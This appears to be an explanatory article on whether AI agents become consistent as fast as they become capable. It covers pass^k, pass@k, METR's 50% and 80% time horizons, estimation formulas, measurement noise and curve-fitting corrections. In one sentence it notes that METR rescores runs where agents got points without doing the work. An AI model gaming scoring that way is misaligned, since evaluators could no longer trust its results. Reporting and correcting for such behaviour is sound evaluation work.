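# Do AI agents become consistent as fast as they become capable? Repeated-run scores and high-reliability time horizons compared with average success

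## What do average success, pass^k and time horizons measure?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a shop's order database, and reading the results. The software that gives the model these tools and runs its loop of actions is called the scaffold. Claude Code and Codex are well-known examples. Companies use agents to write software and answer customers, and the more an agent does on its own, the more its owner needs to know how far to rely on it.

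A single success rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is. An agent can change a flight booking correctly in one conversation and get the identical request wrong in the next. A score of 60% may describe an agent that always completes six tasks in ten, or one that is erratic on all of them. The difference is a nuisance to someone who checks every result, but in unsupervised use, where the agent's actions take effect without a person checking them first, it can determine whether the agent is usable at all. Researchers have therefore devised stricter measures, and two of them, pass^k and the 80% time horizon, recur in the debate on whether agents become consistent as fast as they become capable.

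### Benchmarks and runs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for telling success from failure. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one shop task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. A second language model plays Davis. The agent has tools for reading and changing the order database, plus a document with the shop's rules. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's messages contained both amounts. The run passes only if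 both checks succeed, with no partial credit.

The customer's instructions are the same in every run of this task, and the database always responds to a given command in the same way. But a language model produces text by computing a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the runs differed only because of this sampling, which affected the messages of both the agent and the simulated customer. An early difference can affect the rest of the run. The agent might work out which option saves more before it changes the order, or it might file the exchange straight away. Since the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, filing too early can put the correct outcome out of reach.

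### Average success, pass@k and pass^k

The per-task success rate, written p, is the share of an agent's runs of one task that succeed. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), describes a task in which an agent must repair a neural network's scrambled embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the network. In the per-task results that METR (2026) published in March, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 passed this task in half of its runs (p = 0.5), and its successor, Opus 4.6, passed it in all of them (p = 1).

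Average success, also written pass^1, is the per-task success rate averaged over all tasks in a benchmark. An agent that passes one task in 80% of runs and another in 40% has an average success of 60%. Most reported scores are of this type, and they can hide large differences between kinds of work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated its agents' success rate at 46% on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A separate breakdown by kind of work gave 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. A manager who applied one overall average to all three jobs would check the monitoring too much and the serving code too little.

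Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, averaged over tasks. It suits work where a successful attempt is easy to identify. For example, pass@10 is the relevant measure for a programmer who generates ten versions of a function and keeps one that passes the tests.

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues proposed it for jobs like customer service, where each attempt handles a customer's order and nobody picks the best of several. If eight customers bring the same request, pass^8 is the chance that the agent serves all eight correctly. In their tests, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models and now long superseded, averaged about 61% success on the shop tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. Estimating pass^k requires only the number of successful runs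 for each task.

### Time horizons

A percentage score also depends on how hard the benchmark is. GPT-4o reached 61% on the shop tasks but only about 35% on the airline tasks. This makes scores from different benchmarks hard to compare, and a benchmark stops being informative once models pass nearly everything on it.

METR gets round this by placing tasks on a scale of human working time. Some of its tasks take a person seconds, such as choosing which of a few files probably contains a password. Writing a short script to process a small table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes, Rein told AXRP, and tasks like the embedding repair take machine-learning engineers roughly eight hours. Task length predicted success well. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the models of the day almost always succeeded on tasks under four minutes, but succeeded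 less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours.

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, turned that pattern into a measure. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. For OpenAI's o3, this was around 110 minutes. The 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%, and it is always shorter. METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A reply in the same thread gives wide 95% confidence intervals of 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon.

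To measure time horizons, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a type of average less affected by one very slow person. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then runs the agent on each task several times (six, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*; typically eight, in the March analysis) and fits a single curve for each model, showing how success falls as tasks get longer. The horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

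A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR (2026) noted in January, in a piece on the measure's limits, that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean people can safely hand over every task shorter than two hours. Horizons also depend on the set of tasks used. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity; when it applied the same method to operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

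METR's newest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), come from a wider suite of tasks. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One new task was to design an evaluation for METR's own use, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

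### Variation within a task and between tasks

An agent that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks could pass every such task in half its runs, or it could always pass half of the tasks and never the others. METR says in the questions and answers on its time-horizon page that the reality is "somewhere in between". On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

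For most tasks at GPT-5's 50% horizon, then, success depended on the task and hardly at all on the run. Three imaginary agents show how much this matters. Each attempts 30 tasks of equal length. The third follows METR's split, assuming it has exactly a 50% chance of success on each task with mixed results.

| Imaginary agent | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every task in half its runs | 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
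| Always passes 15 tasks, always fails 15 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always passes 10, always fails 10, passes 10 in half its runs | 50% | 33% | 67% |

All three agents have the same average success, but their owners would have very different experiences. If an agent passes every task half the time, a failed job is worth running again, but no job is safe to leave unsupervised. Rerunning a failed job wastes money when the agent always passes the same 15 tasks, but an owner who has learned which tasks those are can leave the agent to do them unsupervised.

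METR's thirds may be imprecise. Its original suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, according to *How to game the METR plot*, a forum essay. GPT-5's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes comes from that suite, and if the split does too, each third is at most a handful of tasks. Passing every run is also a weak test of consistency when there are only six or eight runs. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task would pass all six runs a little more than half the time, so GPT-5 may sometimes fail some of the tasks it "always" passed. Even so, the results don't fit the idea that every task was a coin flip, because GPT-5 would then have passed all six runs on only about one task in 64.

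Pass^k reflects variation within a task because each task is run several times, but it has to be compared with average success to measure inconsistency. The agent that always passes 15 tasks and always fails the other 15 is perfectly consistent, yet its pass^8 is only 50%, the same as its average success. The drop from average success to pass^k measures inconsistency, and it is zero for that agent and almost 50 points for the one that passes each task half the time.

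An 80% horizon doesn't allow this comparison, because it pools many different tasks. A predicted success rate of 80% at some length may mean that the agent fails one run in five on every task, or that it always fails on one task in five. If the three imaginary agents kept their patterns at every task length, and all had the same average at each length, METR's fit would give them the same 50% horizon and the same 80% horizon. METR runs every task several times, so its raw data contain the information needed to tell these patterns apart. The standard curve doesn't use that information and predicts the same success rate for all tasks of the same length. In its March analysis, METR also tried a variant in which each task has its own success rate, shared by all its runs and scattered around the curve's prediction. This is closer to what GPT-5 did.

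Differences between tasks of the same length are to be expected, because human time is only a stand-in for difficulty, and an uneven one. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in the range where difficulty hardly rises, while its 50% horizon lies above that range, so the same proportional increase in each does not mean the same increase in difficulty.

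Progress from one model to the next mixes capability and consistency in the same way. On the embedding repair, Claude Opus 4.5 passed half its runs and Opus 4.6 passed all of them, a gain in consistency on a task the older model could already do. On another task in METR's published results, training a small chat model, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. That was a gain in capability, since Opus 4.5 had consistently failed. Both changes raise a time horizon, and readers can't tell from the horizon alone which one happened.

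### Lower scores and slower progress

"Reliability lags behind capability" can mean that agents score lower on strict measures than on lenient ones, which is true by definition. Pass^8 can never exceed average success, because eight runs can't all succeed unless the first one does. The two are equal only if the agent passes each task always or never. Similarly, the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon because the fitted curve falls as tasks get longer. GPT-4o's scores of 61% and 25% in 2024 were important for anyone who wanted to put it in charge of refunds, but they don't show a trend.

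The sentence can also mean that the strict measures improve more slowly from model to model, which can't be determined from their definitions. Suppose a successor to GPT-4o had raised average success from 61% to 80% and pass^8 from 25% to 55%. Its pass^8 score would still have been far below its average, but it would have risen by 30 points while the average rose by 19. If the successor had instead scored 75% on average and 30% on pass^8, consistency would have lagged, rising by only 5 points while the average rose by 14. Both outcomes are possible, and finding out which is closer to the truth requires repeated runs of successive models on the same tasks.

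Horizons grow by doubling, so their growth has to be compared in multiples. If a model's 50% horizon goes from one hour to four and its 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 48, the gap between them widens from 48 minutes to more than three hours, but both have quadrupled. The horizon ratio, which is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon of the same model, stays at five. It would rise if the 80% horizon grew more slowly than the 50% horizon. That could happen because agents had become more erratic from run to run, or because tasks of the same length had come to differ more in how hard agents find them.

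## How is pass^k calculated, and how far must it fall below average success?

To judge whether pass^k has improved too slowly, we need to know how quickly it should have improved. Pass^k falls below average success by an amount that depends on how the agent's failures are spread across tasks, and it improves faster as the average rises, even if nothing else about the agent changes.

### The original τ-bench results

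In τ-bench, the benchmark for which Yao and colleagues devised pass^k, the tools enforce part of the written policy. For example, they return an error if the agent charges a card that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules unaided, such as the airline's baggage allowances, which differ by membership level and cabin.

The scoring compares the final database with a goal state, which only works if each task has exactly one correct outcome. To meet this condition, the researchers wrote the customer's instructions, watched an agent attempt the task, and rewrote whatever was ambiguous. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and rechecked the ones it rarely or never passed. A run that breaks the policy can still pass, such as one where the agent files the correct return without asking the customer to confirm.

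GPT-4o averaged 61.2% on the shop tasks, the best of the twelve models, over at least three runs per task. In a separate sample of one run per task, it passed 75 of 115 tasks, or 65.2%, which is four points higher.

### From run counts to an estimate

Suppose an agent passes six of eight runs of one task, and we want pass^2. There are 28 ways to pick two runs out of the eight, and in 15 of them both runs succeeded. The estimate is 15/28, or 54%. In general, for c successes in n runs, Yao and colleagues' estimate is

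C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of this number over all tasks. Pass@k works the same way with failures: it is one minus the share of selections in which every run failed.

A shortcut, which statisticians call the plug-in estimate, is to raise the observed success rate to the power k, giving (c/n)^k. For six successes in eight runs and k = 2, this gives 56%, close to the first formula's 54%. The gap widens as k grows. With 19 successes in 20 runs, the plug-in estimate is 77% for k = 5, compared with 75% from the first formula. For k = 10 the figures are 60% and 50%, and for k = 20 they are 36% and 0%.

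The first formula is correct on average, even though it gives zero to an agent that failed once in 20 runs and surely has some chance of passing 20 in a row. If an agent's true success rate is 95%, its chance of 20 straight successes is 36%. Over many batches of 20 runs, the first formula gives 100% for the 36% of batches that are perfect and 0 for the rest, which averages to the correct 36%. The plug-in formula gives 100% for perfect batches, 36% for those with one failure, 12% for those with two, and so on, which averages to about 52%.

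Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the plug-in is too high because it amounts to drawing k runs from the record and putting each one back before the next draw. One successful run can therefore count several times, whereas real customers each need a fresh run. The excess can be large when there are few runs. If an agent passes a task half the time and researchers run it eight times, its true pass^8 is 0.4%, but the plug-in averages 3.2%. For an agent that passes 80% of the time, the figures are 17% and 32%.

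Some researchers use the plug-in anyway. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows with 20 runs per task, reports it because the unbiased formula gives zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. That's a fair reason for telling weak tasks apart, but a poor one for estimating the benchmark's average, because the errors are all upward and averaging over more tasks won't remove them. A pass^k from that benchmark will therefore be somewhat higher than Yao and colleagues' formula would give for the same runs.

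When k equals the number of runs, the first formula gives the share of tasks that the agent passed every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses it this way, and sorts tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. This score is easy to understand, but it uses only a yes or a no from each task. Extra runs make the estimate much more precise. For a task with a true success rate of 95%, Milletarì and Kundu's exact formula gives the pass^5 estimate a standard error of 42 percentage points from five runs and 20 points from twenty. Averaging over a hundred tasks divides either figure by ten.

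Both formulas assume that the runs are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this requires the outside world to be in the same state at the start of each run. If the first run cancels a flight, the flight must be restored before the second. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that runs can also share hidden conditions, such as the contents of a cache. In an extreme case, a cache is good on half of all days, and the agent always passes on those days and fails on the rest. Its average success rate is 50%. The chance that eight runs all succeed is also 50% if they happen on the same day, but only 0.4% if they happen on eight different days. A researcher who does all the runs in one afternoon may therefore measure a higher pass^k than customers would experience over a month.

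### The lowest and highest possible pass^k

If an agent's true success rate on a task is p, its chance of passing k independent runs is p^k. Pass^k for a benchmark is the mean of p^k over its tasks. This differs from the average success rate raised to the power k, though the two are easy to confuse.

Pass^k can't be higher than average success or lower than (average success)^k. The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality. If p is the success rate on a task, the curve of p^k bends upward, so a task with an above-average success rate raises the mean of p^k more than an equally below-average one lowers it. Pass^k equals the lower limit when the agent has the same success rate on every task.

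At k = 8, the two limits are far apart for an agent with 60% average success. It scores 0.6^8, or 1.7%, if it passes every task 60% of the time, and 60% if it always passes 60% of the tasks and never passes the rest. An agent with GPT-5's split, which always passes a third of the tasks, never passes a third and sometimes passes a third, would score 33.5% if it had a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks. Those mixed tasks contribute a third of its average success but only about 0.1 percentage points of its pass^8.

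If all the shop tasks had been equally hard for GPT-4o, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or 1.9%. The measured figure of just under 25% was about 13 times as high, so its failures must have been concentrated in some of the tasks. An agent that always passed a quarter of the tasks and passed the others slightly less than half the time would fit these figures. GPT-4o's actual success rates were probably more spread out, since GPT-4 Turbo, with 40-odd runs per task, had a broad range of success rates. Part of the reason is that tasks that required more database changes were harder.

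Even so, 25% is far below the upper limit of 61%. More than half of GPT-4o's average success came from passes that it could not reliably repeat.

Two more recent studies allow the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three freely downloadable models on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software issues from GitHub, with automated tests to check each fix. They paired each model with two scaffolds and two temperatures (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words) and ran each combination ten times per task, for 60,000 runs in all. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs such as pricing options or annotating genetic variants.

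| Agent and tasks | k | Average success | Lowest possible pass^k | Measured pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench shop | 8 | 61% | 1.9% | just under 25% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 10.3% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Agents' Last Exam | 5 | 19.3% | 0.03% | 13.8% |

All four agents score far above the lower limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed most of the exam, but it passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 of those in all five runs.

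Bjarnason and colleagues compare the middle two rows and conclude that higher-performing models are more consistent. Devstral-2 lost 14.4 points between average success and pass^5, while DeepSWE-preview lost 18.9. I would not rely on this much when choosing a model, because Devstral-2's consistency seemed to depend on the scaffold. With the other scaffold, it averaged only about 35% and gained 24.9 points between one attempt and the best of five, more than any other combination in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also kept 71% of its average at k = 5, against 45% for DeepSWE-preview, despite having a lower average. The benchmarks differ, so this doesn't make Sonnet the more consistent model, but it does show that a low average doesn't rule out consistency.

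### Why "lag" depends on the starting level

Suppose again that all tasks are equally hard, and that they stay equally hard as the agent improves, so that only its average success changes. If the average rises from 50% to 60%, pass^8 rises only from 0.4% to 1.7%, which makes consistency seem to lag severely. If the average rises from 90% to 95%, pass^8 rises from 43% to 66%, which makes consistency seem to improve much faster than average success.

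Each extra point of average success adds less than a point to pass^8 when the average is below about 74%, and more than a point when it is above. For pass^5, the threshold is 67%. If a series of models climbed steadily from 50% to 95% average success, the gap between average success and pass^8 would therefore widen and then narrow. Researchers could conclude that consistency is lagging or catching up, depending on whether they studied the first few models or the last few.

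Whether pass^8 appears to lag average success also depends on the units. When average success rises from 50% to 60%, it grows by a fifth while pass^8 more than quadruples, so comparing growth rates instead of percentage points shows no lag. When average success rises from 90% to 95%, the share of failed runs halves, but the chance of at least one failure in eight runs only drops from 57% to 34%. Measured by failure rates, pass^8 appears to lag again, even though it gains the most points in this range.

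Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gain in pass^k depends on which ones improve. When an agent goes from never passing a task to passing it half the time, its success rate on that task rises by 50 points, but its pass^8 rises by only 0.4 points. Going from half the time to always adds another 50 points to the success rate and 99.6 points to pass^8. Claude Opus 4.6 went from half the time to always on METR's embedding repair task. On the chat-model task it went from never to always, which raises both measures equally.

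A new model often passes harder tasks some of the time before it passes them every time. If it has just gained many such tasks, its pass^k will be far below its average success, even if it is more consistent than its predecessor on all the tasks the predecessor could do. For a company that wants to hand over the new tasks, consistency has lagged behind capability, but a company that only wants the old ones done has seen an improvement.

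Comparing models with similar averages is a partial remedy, since the upper and lower limits on their pass^k are also similar. That's rarely possible for successive models, whose averages differ by design. Researchers would do better to publish the number of successful runs for each task. Anyone could then check whether the new model has become steadier on the old tasks, and calculate pass^k for any k up to the number of runs.

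### How noisy the measurements are

A trend in pass^k also has to stand out from measurement noise. An agent's runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the model is meant to always choose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). This happens because rounding errors vary with how the server groups and divides its calculations. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent at temperature 0 had to modify Django, a framework for building websites. The model wrote the same first 93 tokens in two runs, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

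Such accidents only partly cancel out over 500 tasks. When Bjarnason and colleagues scored each of an agent's ten passes through the benchmark separately, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't help. They calculate that with typical noise, researchers need about nine passes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Developers often announce gains of that size after a single pass.

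An agent's overall score can be steady even when its results on individual tasks vary widely between runs. DeepSWE-preview's score with the study's second scaffold had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If it had instead had a 34% chance of success on each of 500 tasks, which is the most extreme form of inconsistency, the standard deviation would have been only slightly higher, at 2.1 points.

Simulated customers are another source of noise, one that coding benchmarks don't have. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so much of the variation in their runs may have come from the customer. Later evidence suggests that this randomness has little effect on average success. In *DUMA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents' resistance to attacks, raising the simulated user's temperature from 0 to 1 changed average success only from 71.6% to 73.0%, although success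 on one group of tasks changed by 15 points.

The choice of model to play the customer matters much more. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a GPT-4o agent's success on τ-bench's shop tasks differed by nearly nine points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the average for an unchanged GPT-5.5 agent ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% as the simulated user changed. The simulated user's most damaging fault was straying from the goal in its instructions. This was uncommon, but the agent's success rate was about 52 points lower when it happened.

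Rare faults like this hurt pass^k far more than the average. If the customer strays in one conversation out of twenty, and this halves the chance of success, an otherwise perfect agent still averages 97.5%, but its pass^8 is 82%. Technical errors have the same effect when they count as failures. An error rate of 1% per run would lower an otherwise perfect agent's pass^8 to 92%. Researchers treat these errors differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts a run that ends in a system error as a failure, whereas Sediqin and colleagues exclude runs stopped by problems such as the account running out of credit.

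Later audits found problems with some tasks and scoring rules in the original τ-bench, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). A task that no agent can pass counts as zero in both average success and pass^k. If a tenth of the tasks are like this, both scores are a tenth lower than they would be on the sound tasks alone. Agents look less capable, but the ratio of pass^k to average success stays the same.

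Sediqin and colleagues report the most worrying example of noise. They call a task "varied" if its five runs don't all end in the same band (pass, partial credit or fail). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 of the 87 tasks varied, or 25.3%. In a second campaign with the same configuration on 50 of those tasks, 23 varied, or 46.0%. At the first campaign's rate, a random draw of 50 tasks should have contained about 13 varied ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the two rates, 17% to 35% and 33% to 60%, barely overlap.

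Sediqin and colleagues take this as a sign that five runs are too few to settle how stable an agent is. I agree, but their breakdown by the result of the original recorded run makes me doubt that this is the full explanation. Among tasks with a recorded pass, partial credit and fail, the larger campaign had 5, 9 and 8 varied tasks, and the smaller one had 5, 9 and 9. The average changes in score were also almost identical. We would expect this if the agent was about as stable as before and the 50 tasks happened to include nearly all the unstable ones, which would be strange for a random draw. Whatever the cause, a team that ran only one of the campaigns would have reported that the agent was unstable on either a quarter of its tasks or nearly half, with no sign that the other campaign would give such a different answer.

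In the larger campaign, most of the variation between runs came from a few tasks. The median task's score had a standard deviation of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the standard deviation averaged 0.35 for the tasks whose results varied. Someone with a limited budget could therefore run every task a few times and use the remaining runs on tasks with mixed results, as long as they account for the unequal numbers of runs when they calculate the average.

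More runs can't make up for too few tasks, though. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average success of 48%. As an estimate of success on tasks of that kind in general, this average had a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given a standard error of 2.5 points. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o's pass^8 of about 25% on 115 shop tasks has a margin of error of up to eight points either way. Some of this uncertainty cancels out when comparing two models on the same tasks, because both face the same easy and hard ones.

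With five runs per task and 50 or 66 tasks, even a difference of 16 percentage points between a model and its successor may not mean that consistency has changed. On the 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 varied between runs on 11 tasks, and results for its successor, Opus 5.5, varied on 19, but the two models' confidence intervals overlap. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5, though Sediqin and colleagues treat that difference as no more than a trend.

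## How is the 80% horizon calculated, and how much of its distance from the 50% horizon comes from the method?

In METR's standard calculation, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so tasks have to be about ten times shorter for the agent to pass four in five runs instead of half. The size of this gap, and so how severe the reliability problem looks, depends partly on the method. METR reads both horizons off one curve with two adjustable numbers rather than observing them directly, and other reasonable ways of fitting that curve to the same runs reduce the factor of ten to about five.

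### From runs to a curve

The results for Opus 4.6 come from Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks that predates the wider suite Kinniment and colleagues used in November. Of the 228 tasks, 66 take a person seconds, 157 are software tasks of up to 30 hours, and five are research-engineering tasks that METR rates at eight hours each.

Every run has to count as a pass or a fail. Some tasks are scored on a continuous scale, such as how much faster a program has become, so Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark for each. For most of these tasks, the pass mark is the target the human testers were also trying to reach. For the eight-hour research tasks, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's staff also look for runs where the agent got the points without doing the work, and rescore them if necessary.

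Similar tasks form families of up to 20. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, rather than 16 times.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0%, to success against the logarithm of task length. For a task that takes a person time t, the predicted success rate is

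p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. For each model separately, the software finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

The slope β determines how quickly the odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure, change with task length. The formula gives odds of (h/t)^β, so halving the task length multiplies the odds by 2^β. With a slope of 1, this doubles the odds. The standard fit for Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.6, so halving the length multiplies the odds by only about 1.5.

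A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one. Setting (h/t)^β equal to 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

The horizon ratio, h divided by this length, is therefore 4^(1/β), which depends only on the slope β. A slope of 1 gives a ratio of 4, and a slope of 0.6 gives a ratio of about 10.

Since the curve has only two adjustable numbers, every task affects both horizons. As METR pointed out in January, a model can get better at tasks it passes only a fifth of the time and have a shorter 80% horizon as a result. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, so it falls below 80% at a shorter task length, even though the model hasn't become worse at anything.

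A few tasks can change the horizon substantially. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The public tasks include all five research-engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. On one, which involved getting a language model to solve competition programming problems in Rust, the success rate rose from 25% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, so either horizon is defensible.

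Changing the task suite also changes the results for older models. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Its confidence intervals reflect this, because METR repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks and runs and refits the curve to each sample.

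### The regularisation error

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit included a regularisation term, a penalty used to stop a curve from fitting noise too closely. The penalty grew with the square of the slope, so it favoured slopes near zero. There was no good reason to expect the true slopes to be that small, and the penalty made every model's curve slightly too flat.

A flatter curve generally lowers the 80% horizon, but its effect on the 50% horizon depends on the model. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's 50% horizon, and a flatter curve that still roughly matches the results on those tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. When METR removed the penalty, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The 80% horizons changed most for earlier models.

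GPT-5's widely reported 50% and 80% horizons, 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, predate this correction. Anyone who compares an old model's uncorrected 80% horizon with a new model's corrected one will overestimate the growth.

### Failures on very short tasks

The correction didn't solve a bigger problem with the logistic curve, which is that it comes extremely close to 100% for short tasks, while real agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. These failures have an outsized influence on the slope because the software scores a curve by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to each result. A failure lowers the score by 0.7 if the curve predicted 50% success, but by 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%.

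The software can reduce that penalty by fitting a flatter curve, which gives a less confident prediction for short tasks. But the same slope applies at every length, so the curve also becomes too flat for tasks that take hours. This moves the 80% horizon towards shorter tasks and the 50% horizon towards longer ones. Results on very long tasks could limit these shifts, but the suite has no tasks over 30 hours. Opus 4.6 is especially sensitive to this problem because its 50% horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

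METR showed the size of the effect by counting every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell from ten to about four.

If an agent fails one trivial task in fifty, we learn very little about whether it passes 80% of one-hour tasks or 80% of two-hour tasks. Yet those failures strongly affect the 80% horizon estimated from the standard curve. They still matter to anyone who leaves an agent unsupervised.

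As one fix, METR multiplied the whole curve by 0.995, so that the predicted failure rate is at least one in 200 at any task length. METR took the number from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. The change only reduced the ratio for Opus 4.6 from about ten to about nine. Presumably Opus 4.6 fails short tasks more often than once in 200 runs, so most of the distortion remained.

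### Noisy human times

The curve also depends on how long each task takes a person, which METR knows only roughly. It estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen say that METR has no valid human time for 29% of tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four.

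Suppose METR lists a task at 20 minutes when it takes people two hours. An agent will probably fail it more often than other 20-minute tasks, which lowers the success rate at the short end. The opposite mistake puts an easy task among the two-hour ones and raises the success rate there. Both mistakes flatten the curve. The 80% horizon is more sensitive to tasks whose listed times are too short, so METR expects these errors to bias it down.

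For the strongest models, it probably also biases the 50% horizon upward. Many of the longest listed task times are probably overestimates, just as the top scorers on a test probably include people who got lucky. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

Another bias works in the opposite direction and may make the listed task lengths too short. Kwa and colleagues used only the times of successful attempts, and on long tasks people often failed more than half the time. If someone gives up on a hard task after six hours, those hours don't affect its listed length. When the researchers applied the horizon method to the human testers, they got a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, even though they paid people to work for up to eight hours. They consider this figure artificially low, partly because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving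 up early and moving on to another task.

METR can't remove the noise from its data, so it used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), a method that adds more noise and measures the effect. At each of several noise levels, METR created 200 copies of the dataset with extra random errors in the human times and fitted the curve to each copy. It then extended the trend backwards to estimate what the horizons would be with no noise.

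For Opus 4.6, this correction reduces the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises the 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons falls from about ten to six. These numbers are very uncertain. When METR added roughly as much noise as the data already contained, the 50% horizon increased by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

### One slope for all models

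METR also tried fitting a single slope to all models while letting each model have its own 50% horizon. This gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours, a ratio of about five.

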